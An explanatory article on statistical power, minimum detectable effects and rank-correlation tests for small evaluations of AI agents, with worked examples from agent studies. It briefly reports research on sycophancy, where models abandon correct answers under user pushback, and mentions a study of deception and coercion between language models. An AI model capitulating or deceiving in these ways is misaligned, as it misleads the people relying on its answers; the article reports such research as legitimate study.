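# Statistical power and minimum detectable effects in small evaluations of AI agents

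## Power and the minimum detectable effect

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect is real. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. Researchers who run trials in medicine, psychology or economics calculate one or the other before they collect data. These calculations matter for studies of AI agents (language models that act over many steps, in software or in a simulated world) because many of those studies rely on a few dozen recorded runs. Researchers often use these runs to support mechanism claims, which are about what drives a behaviour or a score, as well as to measure how often an agent succeeds. A few dozen runs can be plenty to test one mechanism claim but far too few to test another.

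### What agent studies measure, and why their samples are small

A trajectory is the full record of one agent run on one task, from the first action to the final outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) formally defines it as the ordered sequence of all messages in the run, including replies from tools and the environment as well as the model's own text, since both affect what the model does next. A turn is one action and the observation that follows it. An endpoint is the single number, computed by a stated rule, that researchers use to judge a claim, such as the share of tasks solved or the difference between two agents' success rates.

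Long agent runs are expensive. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The full evaluation cost about $100,000 in model inference, yet it included only three runs of each model on each task. The average cost per task ranged across models from under $4 to $89.90. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on a replay of world events, reports about $50 for a single run with one model and $150 with another. Costs also add up on shorter tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for running one agent on eight benchmarks.

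The work of reading runs also limits how many a study can include. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts annotated 289 runs. Each of the longer runs took each expert about 31 minutes, and the whole job took about 346 hours. A failed run in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, averages 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, so the team had a language model flag suspect passages before the human annotators started. *Failure as a Process* (2026) similarly gave its annotators model-written drafts to help them cover 1,794 trajectories. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) left all the annotation to a language model and still completed only 96 records within its budget.

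Claims about mechanism can require additional runs. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, used ALFWorld, a simulated household, to audit scores that assign credit for an outcome to individual turns. To estimate what a turn contributed, Zhang restored the state just before it, executed either the agent's own action or an alternative, and let the agent continue from there. Two rounds of this, at four turns in each of 43 trajectories, took 27,520 continuations.

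Some studies use larger samples. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, but they were studying success rates. Unit tests scored each run automatically, so nobody had to interpret individual turns.

### From the standard error to the MDE

Suppose two agents each complete 50 independent runs, both succeed close to half the time, and the endpoint is the difference between their success rates. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero. The significance level, conventionally 5%, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true (a false positive). Power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists.

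Another 50 runs would give a somewhat different success rate. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling. For a success rate p over n independent runs, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 7.1 percentage points when p = 0.5 and n = 50. When two estimates are independent, the squared standard errors add, so the difference between two such success rates has a standard error of √(7.1² + 7.1²), or 10 points.

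A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true difference. A result is significant in a two-sided 5% test when the interval excludes zero, which happens when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 10 points, the significance threshold is 19.6 points, or about 20.

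Now let the true difference be δ. Estimates scatter around δ in a bell curve with the same standard error, and power is the share of that curve beyond the threshold. Eighty per cent of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power that point has to coincide with the threshold, so δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, and therefore

$$\mathrm{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \mathrm{SE} = 2.80 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

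In the example the MDE is 28 points. One agent would have to succeed in 36% of runs and the other in 64% before the study had an 80% chance of telling them apart. (At those rates the standard error drops slightly, to 9.6 points, and the exact answer is nearer 27.)

The 1.96 comes from the significance level; a stricter 1% test replaces it with 2.58. The 0.84 comes from the power, and raising power to 90% replaces it with 1.28. At 50% power it is zero, because a study has an even chance of detecting a true effect that is exactly at the significance threshold. The design affects the MDE only through the standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the MDE takes four times as many runs. For two agents near 50% success, an MDE of 10 points requires 392 runs per agent, and an MDE of 5 points requires 1,568.

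The multiplier is slightly larger for small samples. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, takes the multiplier's two numbers from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. For a mean over 30 trajectories, this raises the multiplier from 2.80 to about 2.90.

### Why an estimate below the MDE can be significant

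Suppose the two-agent study finds a difference of 22 points. This is below the MDE of 28 but still statistically significant, because it is 2.2 standard errors from zero and the threshold is 1.96. The confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 41.6 points. An estimate below the MDE can be significant because the threshold applies to the study's estimate, while the MDE describes a true effect, which nobody observes. When the true difference is 28 points, half of all estimates fall below 28, and most of those still exceed the 19.6 points needed for significance. *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, a note from the social-policy research organisation MDRC, gives the rule of thumb that an estimate 70% as large as the MDE will be significant. The 70% is 1.96 divided by 2.80.

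The same arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about the 22-point difference. If the standard error stays at 10 points, the true difference determines both the chance of a significant result in the right direction and the average size of the estimates that reach significance, as follows.

| True difference (points) | Chance of a significant result in the right direction | Average estimate among those results (points) |
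|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 24 |
| 10 | 17% | 25 |
| 20 | 52% | 28 |
| 28 | 80% | 32 |
| 40 | 98% | 41 |

If the agents truly differ by 10 points, most such studies find no significant difference, and those that do find one report a gap that is on average two and a half times the true one. This exaggeration occurs because an estimate must be at least 19.6 points to count as significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) uses the established name for it, Type M error (M for magnitude), and points out that small studies also raise the risk of a significant result with the wrong sign.

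They also warn against computing power after the fact from the observed effect. Using the observed 22 points as the true effect gives a power of 59%, but that figure only re-expresses the estimate and its standard error, so it adds no information about what the design could detect.

This happened in a pre-registered agent study, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which tested whether a code-quality score predicts how many tokens language models spend on reviewing 465 proposed code changes. The MDE was larger than the smallest effect in the pilot data, and the pilot data suggested that each of the three models would need more than 465 changes. All three confidence intervals still excluded zero, but one did so only when the analysis included review sessions that an automatic guard had cut short, which makes that result the weakest of the three.

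### Primary, secondary and descriptive

An MDE is specific to an endpoint, so one set of trajectories can have several very different MDEs. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between language models, the headline effects are pooled over model pairs and environments and are detectable at 2 to 3 points. Effects in one environment, pooled over 18 model pairs, are detectable at 10 points or less. For a single pair of models in a single environment, at the smaller of the sample sizes considered, even an effect of just under 40 points does not reach 80% power.

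Researchers therefore have to say how they will use each number, and they usually distinguish three kinds. The primary endpoint decides the study's main claim; researchers name it before seeing the data and plan the study around its MDE. A secondary endpoint also has a planned test, but it bears on a further claim and cannot establish the main one if the primary endpoint fails. Testing several endpoints also calls for a correction to the significance level. A descriptive estimate is reported with its uncertainty but is not used to accept or reject a claim.

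A study can account for low power when choosing its primary endpoint. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, the first hypothesis required the effect to point in the same direction for all three models. It involved no significance test, because the power calculation had shown that such a test might well fail. A study can also report a descriptive interval for an estimate and test the estimate separately. Zhang reports a median correlation of 0.114 between one automated judge's scores and the measured contribution of turns. Zhang labels the interval from 0.027 to 0.168 descriptive and takes the p-value from a permutation test, which compares the observed correlation with correlations computed from shuffled scores.

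### How power analysis reached language-model evaluation

Card and colleagues trace the convention of 80% power to the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1962. They applied power analysis to natural-language processing, where few researchers had used it, by examining papers that claimed improvements on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. On GLUE's smallest test set, WNLI, which has 147 items, the estimated MDE was 5.26 points, while the average claimed improvement was 1.72 points. The MDE also exceeded the average claimed improvement on two test sets with more than 1,700 items each. By their estimate, only 46% of the past comparisons would have had adequate power.

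For designs that no simple formula fits, the recommended method is simulation. The analyst assumes an effect and a level of noise, generates an artificial dataset of the planned size, runs the planned test on it, and repeats this thousands of times. Power is the share of repetitions that give a significant result with the right sign. The simulated design has to match the real one, which is easy to get wrong. An early analysis for *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate when they act, simulated one model call per condition when the study had averaged two or three. The corrected figures were roughly twice as favourable. With two calls per condition and twelve matched sets of cases, the design has power of 0.77 to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations and 0.33 to detect a difference of 0.5. Doubling the sets to twenty-four raises power to 0.98 and 0.66 respectively.

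Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplied a general formula for comparing two language models, A and B, on the same questions. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the benchmark stands for, and gives the number needed as

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The two z terms are the usual 1.96 and 0.84, and δ is the MDE. The term ω² is the variance of the models' true score difference from question to question. The σ² terms are the noise in each model's answers to a fixed question, and the K terms are the number of answers sampled per question, so repeated runs reduce the effect of this noise but don't change ω². Solving for δ gives the 2.80 rule again, with the standard error written out in its parts. Miller's example sets ω² to 1/9 and ignores answer noise, so detecting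 a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

Much of the formula's advantage comes from pairing. When both models answer the same questions, the shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. If the two agents in the 50-run example had attempted the same 50 tasks, with outcomes correlated at 0.5, the standard error would have fallen from 10 points to 7.1 and the MDE from 28 to about 20, without any extra runs.

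Dependence within one agent's data, by contrast, increases the standard error. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent observations, and when Miller corrected for this on one reading benchmark, the standard error tripled. Turns within a trajectory are not independent either. To adjust for this kind of dependence, J-PAL divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations per cluster and the intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of total variation that lies between clusters. With an ICC of 0.3, the 1,000 turns in fifty 20-turn trajectories estimate an average over turns about as precisely as 149 independent turns would.

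By 2026 the advice to run a power analysis before commissioning an evaluation had appeared in texts for people who build agents, such as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on Miller and on Card and colleagues.

All of these formulas assume that estimates follow a normal curve, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this assumption on small samples. They drew 100 values for a model's true success rate and simulated 200 datasets for each value at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller datasets did worse. A test built on such an interval rejects a true null hypothesis more often than the stated 5%.

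The normal interval fails when an agent succeeds in every run or in none. An agent that succeeds in 20 runs out of 20 has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100% on the same data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that start from a uniform prior over success rates. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, did not perform well. This is a concern for agent research, where the bootstrap is a common choice for endpoints with no textbook formula. Zhang's descriptive intervals, for example, come from resampling trajectories. However, Bowyer and colleagues did not test medians of correlations.

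The sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe depends on the problem. The approximation is unlikely to mislead in Miller's example, which has close to a thousand questions. With 20 or 30 trajectories, an MDE of 2.80 standard errors is a planning figure and probably slightly optimistic, so it is worth checking by simulation with the test the study will use.

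## Computing the smallest detectable rank correlation

Researchers usually compare two agents by the difference between their success rates, but they often test a claim about mechanism with a correlation. In the simplest design, each of n trajectories supplies two numbers, such as its length in turns and its score from a judge model, and the endpoint is a single correlation across the n pairs. A correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so estimates of a strong correlation do not scatter symmetrically around the true value. The 2.80 rule therefore gives the MDE only after a change of scale.

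### Correlating ranks

The Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation formula to the ranks. It is 1 when the two quantities put the trajectories in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. If no two values are equal, there is a shortcut:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d is the difference between a trajectory's two ranks. Tied values each receive the mean of the ranks they occupy. The shortcut formula is not exact when there are ties, so software correlates the ranks directly. Below, r_s is the sample correlation and ρ is the true correlation.

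*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) provides a small example. It studies sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated, and in one condition the user then told the model that its answer was wrong. Each model's truth-bias is the share of reviews it called genuine before any pressure. Its capitulation rate is the share of trials in which it gave up a correct answer after the user objected. The units are models instead of trajectories, but the arithmetic is the same.

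| Model | Truth-bias | Rank | Capitulation rate | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.5% | 1 | 14.5% | 2 | 1 |
| o3 | 50.5% | 2 | 18.0% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.5% | 3 | 27.5% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.5% | 4 | 24.0% | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.0% | 5 | 19.5% | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 6 | 13.0% | 1 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 38, so r_s = 1 − 228/210 = −0.09. Jittham reports the Pearson correlation, −0.16, which is much more sensitive to GPT-4.1's extreme truth-bias of 92.5%. If that figure had been 70%, the Pearson correlation would have been +0.13, but the Spearman correlation would still have been −0.09, because GPT-4.1 would still have had the highest truth-bias of the six.

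Rank correlation often suits agent data. Token counts and costs are skewed by a few very long runs. Success rates are bounded at 0 and 100%, and they cluster near a bound when the agent almost always fails or almost always succeeds. A judge model's score on a five-point scale is ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 but the step between them need not equal the step from 1 to 2. The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values, so it is the same for token counts as for their logarithms.

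In simulations, De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, found that the Pearson and Spearman correlations have similar average values for normally distributed variables, but that Spearman varies somewhat more from sample to sample, especially when the true correlation is strong. With heavy-tailed variables, Pearson varied more, and choosing Spearman could cut the standard deviation by about 20%. Using ranks doesn't help when a relationship changes direction. If agents succeed most often in trajectories of medium length, the rank correlation between length and success can be close to zero even though the two are strongly related.

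### Fisher's transform and the MDE

The statistician Ronald Fisher found a scale on which correlations behave almost like ordinary averages. His transform is

$$z = \operatorname{atanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

It hardly changes values near zero but stretches the ends of the range, so 0.1 becomes 0.100, 0.5 becomes 0.549 and 0.9 becomes 1.472. On the new scale the estimates are roughly normal, and their standard error depends mainly on n. For the Pearson correlation it is 1/√(n − 3). For the Spearman correlation, Fieller, Hartley and Pearson proposed in 1957 a variance that is 6% larger:

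$$\mathrm{SE}_z = \sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}$$

The MDE is 2.80 of these standard errors. The inverse function, tanh, turns the answer back into a correlation:

$$\mathrm{MDE} = \tanh\left(2.80 \times \sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}\right)$$

With 30 trajectories, the standard error is √(1.06/27) = 0.198. Multiplying by 2.80 gives 0.555, and tanh(0.555) is 0.50. Using 1.96 instead of 2.80 gives the significance threshold, tanh(0.388) = 0.37. An observed correlation is therefore significant if it is beyond ±0.37, but the true correlation has to be about 0.50 for this to happen 80% of the time.

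The constant 1.06 is an approximation. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed replacing it with 1 + ρ²/2, so that the variance grows with the strength of the correlation. The table gives the threshold and the MDE from the 1.06 formula, then the MDE using their variance. The equation for the last column has ρ on both sides, so its values come from repeated substitution.

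| n | Significance threshold (1.06) | MDE (1.06) | MDE (Bonett and Wright) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 21 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A study with 10 or 15 trajectories can reliably detect only very strong correlations. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 322 meta-analyses in social psychology, in which the average absolute correlation was 0.21 and 95% were below 0.5. Nobody has shown that correlations in agent data follow the same distribution, but a researcher who designs a study to detect a correlation of 0.7 needs a specific reason to expect one that large.

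Turning the formula round gives the number of trajectories needed to detect a chosen correlation:

$$n = 3 + 1.06\left(\frac{2.80}{\operatorname{atanh}(\rho)}\right)^2$$

Detecting a rank correlation of 0.5 takes 31 trajectories, 0.3 takes 90, and 0.2 takes 206. These are planning figures, and other methods give somewhat different ones. *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, assumes 90% power and lists 46 observations for a Spearman correlation of 0.5 and 130 for 0.3. With the multiplier for 90% power, 3.24, the formula above gives 40 and 120. If a few extra runs are feasible, the larger figure is the safer choice.

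### Choosing between the variance formulas

Bonett and Wright studied confidence intervals, for which their variance is better when the correlation is strong. They simulated 20,000 samples for each combination of true correlation and sample size. With a true correlation of 0.9 and 20 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.4% of the time when built with 1.06 and 95.1% of the time when built with 1 + ρ²/2. At a true correlation of 0.3, the rates were 95.2% and 95.3%, so the choice made no practical difference.

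For a test, the variance depends on which value of ρ goes into it. May, Ketchum and Looney, in *Simplified Tools for Sample Size Determination for Correlation Coefficient Inference*, specify the value under the null hypothesis. When that value is zero, the variance shrinks to 1/(n − 3), the same as for Pearson, and the MDE at n = 30 drops to 0.49. The last column of the table goes to the other extreme by using the variance at the MDE throughout, which is too pessimistic because the significance threshold depends only on what happens when ρ is zero. A stricter calculation uses the null variance for the threshold and the larger variance for the power:

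$$\operatorname{atanh}(\rho) = \frac{1.96 + 0.84\sqrt{1+\rho^2/2}}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

At every sample size in the table, this gives an MDE within 0.01 of the one from the 1.06 formula, so the simpler formula is good enough for planning a test if its assumptions hold.

It leaves out a small bias in the Spearman correlation, which in small samples is on average closer to zero than the true value. Under de Winter and colleagues' formula for normally distributed variables, a true correlation of 0.5 produces an average estimate of about 0.485 with 30 observations and 0.46 with 10. The MDEs at the top of the table are therefore slightly too low.

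### Detecting a correlation and measuring it

A study may have enough trajectories to detect a correlation but far too few to measure it precisely. If a study with 31 trajectories observes a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.74, a range from weak to strong. According to Bonett and Wright, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.3 takes 111 observations, and a width of 0.2 takes 246.

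May and colleagues argue that zero is usually the wrong null hypothesis for a correlation, since researchers seldom care only whether a correlation exists. In their example, 30 observations with a Pearson correlation of 0.361 give a p-value of 0.0495 and a confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.638. They propose testing against the smallest correlation that would matter. The sample-size formula then uses atanh(ρ₁) − atanh(ρ₀) in place of atanh(ρ), where ρ₀ is the null value and ρ₁ the true one, and the variance is calculated from ρ₀. Showing that a true correlation of 0.5 differs from 0.3 takes 146 observations, compared with about 30 to show that it differs from zero.

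The objection is strong when researchers want to substitute one quantity for another. A judge model whose scores correlate at 0.1 with the true quality of a run is of little use, even if the correlation is certainly real. The objection is weaker when a claim about mechanism predicts no relationship at all, because the test against zero is then the relevant one. Also, 146 trajectories are often beyond an agent study's budget, and May and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for applied research in general.

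Few researchers do any of these calculations. May and colleagues reviewed 111 clinical articles from 2014 that presented correlation results, and none of the articles justified its sample size. None of the four software packages they examined could calculate a sample size for a Spearman correlation.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the two quantities have no ties and that some monotonic transformation would make them jointly normal. Agent data can violate both assumptions, and very small samples cause another problem.

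Ties are common because many agent endpoints take only a few values, with binary outcomes as the extreme case. If 10 of 20 trajectories succeed, the largest possible Spearman correlation between success and a quantity without ties is 0.87. If only two succeed, the maximum is 0.52. The formula gives an MDE of 0.60 for 20 trajectories, which is above that maximum, so it can't be used to judge the study's power.

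Joint normality matters because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose that longer trajectories do better on hard tasks, where persistence helps, and worse on easy ones, where a long run suggests confusion. Over an even mixture of these tasks, the correlation can be zero even though the outcome depends on length. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, simulated this kind of data by mixing two groups with correlations of 0.9 and −0.9. The overall correlation was zero, so a one-sided 5% test should have rejected in 5% of samples. The standard t test rejected in 9.4% of samples with 10 observations and in 9.5% with 200, so collecting more data did not help. With points spread evenly around a circle, the same test rejected too rarely, in 1.2% of samples or fewer.

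The false-positive rate is high because the usual standard error is too small for the mixture. Trajectories in the mixture that are extreme on one quantity tend to be extreme on the other, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one. These points strongly influence the correlation, so its value depends heavily on how many of each kind are in the sample. A false-positive rate of 9.5% implies a standard error about a quarter larger than the usual one. If the same were true of a study with 30 trajectories, its MDE would be about 0.60 instead of 0.50.

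An ordinary permutation test, which compares the observed correlation with those from shuffled data, has the same flaw. Shuffling removes every form of dependence, so the test is valid for the hypothesis that the quantities are independent but can be wrong for the hypothesis that their correlation is zero. In the mixture it rejected about as often as the t test did. Yu and Hutson correct it by dividing the correlation by an estimate of its own variability. If a and b are the ranks minus their means, the estimate is

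$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{\tfrac1n\sum a_i^2 b_i^2}{\left(\tfrac1n\sum a_i^2\right)\left(\tfrac1n\sum b_i^2\right)}$$

and the test statistic is r_s/τ̂, recomputed after every shuffle. This "studentized" test rejected in between 4.6% and 5.7% of samples across the simulated distributions, even with 10 observations.

The correction can change whether a result is statistically significant. Yu and Hutson took 18 tumour samples from a breast cancer dataset and found a rank correlation of 0.41 between the activity of two genes. The one-sided p-value was 0.047 from the t test, 0.033 from the ordinary permutation test and 0.081 from the studentized one. In the full set of about 1,200 samples, all but one of the tests they compared gave p-values above 0.5. This is one example, and a small subset can mislead by chance under any test, so the simulations are better evidence.

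With very few observations, the number of possible orderings limits how small a p-value can be. A set of n untied values has n! orderings, all equally likely under independence. A two-sided test must count at least two of them, the perfect match and its exact reverse, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/n!, as *The Failure of the Law of Brevity in Two New World Primates* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández, 2012) shows. For n = 4 this is 2/24, or 0.083, so four observations can never reach the 5% level. For n = 5 it is 0.017, but only a perfect correlation is significant, because the next value down, 0.9, has a p-value of 0.083. Zhang's household audit replayed four turns in each trajectory, so a correlation within one trajectory could not be significant alone, and the audit's endpoint is a median over many trajectories.

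At n = 6 the formula's threshold of 0.82 is also too lenient. An observed correlation of 0.829 would count as significant, but its exact p-value, computed over all 720 orderings, is 0.058. The exact threshold is 0.886, with a p-value of 0.033. By n = 10 the exact threshold is 0.648, close to the formula's 0.643.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández studied whether animals use shorter calls more often, as humans do with words. Researchers had found the pattern in dolphins (31 behaviours, r_s = −0.51) and Formosan macaques (35 calls, r_s = −0.43), but not in golden-backed uakaris (7 calls), common marmosets (12) or ravens (18). The formula gives MDEs of 0.89, 0.74 and 0.63 for uakaris, marmosets and ravens, all larger in magnitude than the correlations found in dolphins and macaques. Failing to find the pattern is therefore weak evidence that these three species lack it. More recordings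 would not have lowered the MDEs, because n was the number of call types, which is limited in each species. Agent researchers face the same limit when n is the number of available models or the number of tasks in a benchmark.

A one-sided test is a partial remedy. It halves the smallest possible p-value to 1/n!, so a perfect correlation over four observations becomes significant, with p = 0.042. But researchers must choose the direction before they see the data, and the test cannot detect a correlation in the opposite direction.

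### Finding the MDE by simulation

Simulation avoids most of these problems because it can reproduce the study's sample size, measurement scale and test. The procedure for one rank correlation is as follows.

1. Fix the number of trajectories, the scale of each quantity, the test and the significance level.
2. Choose a true rank correlation ρ and convert it to the matching Pearson correlation with ρₚ = 2 sin(πρ/6), the relation for normal variables in de Winter and colleagues. A rank correlation of 0.5 corresponds to ρₚ = 0.518.
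3. For each trajectory, draw two independent standard normal numbers, u and v. Set x = u and y = ρₚu + √(1 − ρₚ²)v.
4. Convert x and y to the scales of the real data. If pilot runs received judge scores of 1 to 5 in certain proportions, cut x at the points that reproduce those proportions. If y stands for a success rate over eight re-runs, turn it into a success probability and draw eight outcomes, so that the simulation includes the measurement noise.
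5. Compute r_s with mean ranks for ties, and run the planned test. For a two-sided studentized permutation test, shuffle one set of ranks at least 1,000 times and take the share of shuffles in which the absolute value of r_s/τ̂ is at least as large as in the unshuffled data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least 2,000 times. Power is the share of repetitions with a significant result in the right direction. With 2,000 repetitions, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 points.
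7. Repeat the whole procedure over a range of values of ρ, in steps of 0.05 for example. The MDE is the smallest value at which power reaches 80%.
8. Set ρ to zero and check that the test rejects in about 5% of repetitions. Then do the same with a mixture of two groups whose correlations cancel out. If the second check gives a rate well above 5%, the test is not safe for data with that kind of dependence.

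The resulting MDE refers to the correlation between the underlying quantities. It will usually be larger than the figure in the table because the coarser scales and the noise in step 4 weaken the correlation between the recorded values. A useful check on the code is to run the simulation with 30 trajectories, no ties and no noise, which should return a value close to 0.50.

The least certain input is the shape of the data. Pilot runs give some idea of how often each score occurs, but a dozen runs provide little information about rare scores or unusual forms of dependence. Running the simulation under two or three plausible shapes shows how much the MDE depends on the assumed shape.

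### A correlation across six models

Jittham computed the correlation between truth-bias and capitulation to test for a ceiling effect. GPT-4.1 had the lowest capitulation rate of the six models, but it had also called 92.5% of the reviews genuine before any pressure, so it had little room to drift further in that direction. Its low rate might therefore reflect a ceiling rather than resistance to pressure. If this explanation applied to models in general, those with a high truth-bias would tend to capitulate less, and the correlation would be negative.

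The correlation was −0.16, with a p-value of 0.77. With six models, the MDE for a Pearson correlation is 0.92, so the study could reliably have detected only an almost perfect relationship. Jittham gives an approximate 95% interval of −0.85 to 0.70 (the standard Fisher calculation gives −0.86 to 0.75) and estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.50 with 80% power would take about 29 models. The paper's power analysis correctly describes the result as inconclusive and not as evidence against a ceiling effect, since the interval includes strong correlations in both directions. Another appendix uses the same coefficient to support the claim that truth-bias does not straightforwardly predict capitulation, but six models are too few to establish this.

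The estimate is as fragile as the interval suggests. Without GPT-4.1, the Pearson correlation among the remaining five models is +0.54 and the Spearman correlation is +0.60. With 4,800 judgements, the study estimates each model's two rates fairly precisely, but it still has only six points from which to estimate the correlation.

Jittham recommends that future work evaluate at least 15 to 20 models, which is fewer than the paper's own figure of 29. If the true correlation were 0.50, a study would have a 48% chance of detecting it with 15 models and a 62% chance with 20.

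## When the endpoint is a median of correlations within trajectories

A score meant to identify the turns that mattered in a trajectory should rank that trajectory's turns in the right order. To test this, researchers can compute a correlation within each trajectory and take the median over trajectories, as Zhang did in the audit of credit scores. A single correlation across trajectories cannot show whether the order is right. The earlier table of MDEs does not apply to the median, because the median's precision depends on the number of turns as well as the number of trajectories.

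### The credit audit

In reinforcement learning, an agent often receives one reward per run, based on whether the task succeeded. Credit scores divide that reward among the turns so that training can reinforce the actions that helped. Zhang tested whether two such scores rank a run's turns in the same order as their measured effects on success.

ALFWorld describes a household in text, and the agent types commands until it completes the task or reaches the 50-turn limit. The audit's main arm has 50 trajectories from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. A smaller arm has 28 trajectories from a Llama model, and Zhang treats the comparison between the two models as descriptive.

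To measure a turn's effect by replay, Zhang ran the agent's own action three times, and did the same for each of four alternative actions sampled from the same model. The replay contrast is the success rate after the agent's own action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. If the agent's own action led to success in two runs out of three and the alternatives in three out of twelve, the contrast would be 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42. Zhang attempted this at 2,034 turns and obtained four distinct alternatives at 1,768 of them, for a total of 27,318 runs. (The 27,520 continuations mentioned earlier belong to a later replay, which covered only four turns per trajectory but ran each action many more times.)

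The first score, implicit credit, is adapted from a training method called HCAPO and uses the agent's own model. Zhang added the run's outcome to the prompt, then computed the probability that the model assigned to the action it had taken. To get the score, Zhang divided the average log-probability of the action's tokens by five, exponentiated it, divided the result by the trajectory's average, and limited this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. The second score comes from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which acted as a judge and rated each turn −1, 0 or 1, using a prompt adapted from another training method, TARL.

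Zhang computed the Spearman correlation between a score and the replay contrast across the turns of each trajectory. The median of these correlations is the score's rank fidelity. After exclusions, the median is taken over 37 trajectories for implicit credit and 32 for the judge.

### Two sources of variation

The correlations in different trajectories vary for two reasons. The true correlation may differ from one trajectory to the next, for example because a score works well on tasks with a clear turning point and badly on tasks where the agent wanders. Each correlation also contains sampling error, because a trajectory has a limited number of turns. The two variances add up:

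$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \tau^2 + \frac{1}{m-1}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true correlations (the true spread), and m is the number of turns per trajectory. The second term is the variance of a rank correlation between two unrelated lists of m values. This value is exact, with or without ties, if every ordering of one list against the other is equally likely. The sampling variance is smaller when the true correlation is strong.

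The standard error of the median over n trajectories is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{median}} \approx 1.25\,\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 1/(m-1)}{n}}$$

The factor 1.25 is √(π/2), the ratio of the median's standard error to the mean's in large samples from a normal distribution. As before, the MDE is 2.80 standard errors. Fisher's transform is unnecessary for correlations this close to zero.

Suppose a study has 27 trajectories of 40 turns each and a true spread of 0.15. These values are invented, though the turn count is close to the audit's average of 35 usable turns. The variance of one trajectory's correlation is 0.0225 + 0.0256 = 0.0481, so its standard deviation is 0.219. The standard error of the median is 1.25 × 0.219/√27 = 0.053, and the MDE is about 0.15. For a single correlation across the same 27 trajectories, the MDE is 0.53. The two MDEs concern different claims, so the median's smaller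 MDE doesn't make it a better test of a relationship across trajectories. But a study can be large enough to detect a weak relationship within trajectories and still miss a fairly strong one across them.

The table gives the MDE for other numbers of turns and trajectories, with the true spread still at 0.15.

| Trajectories | 10 turns each | 20 turns each | 40 turns each | 80 turns each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
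| 27 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 54 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
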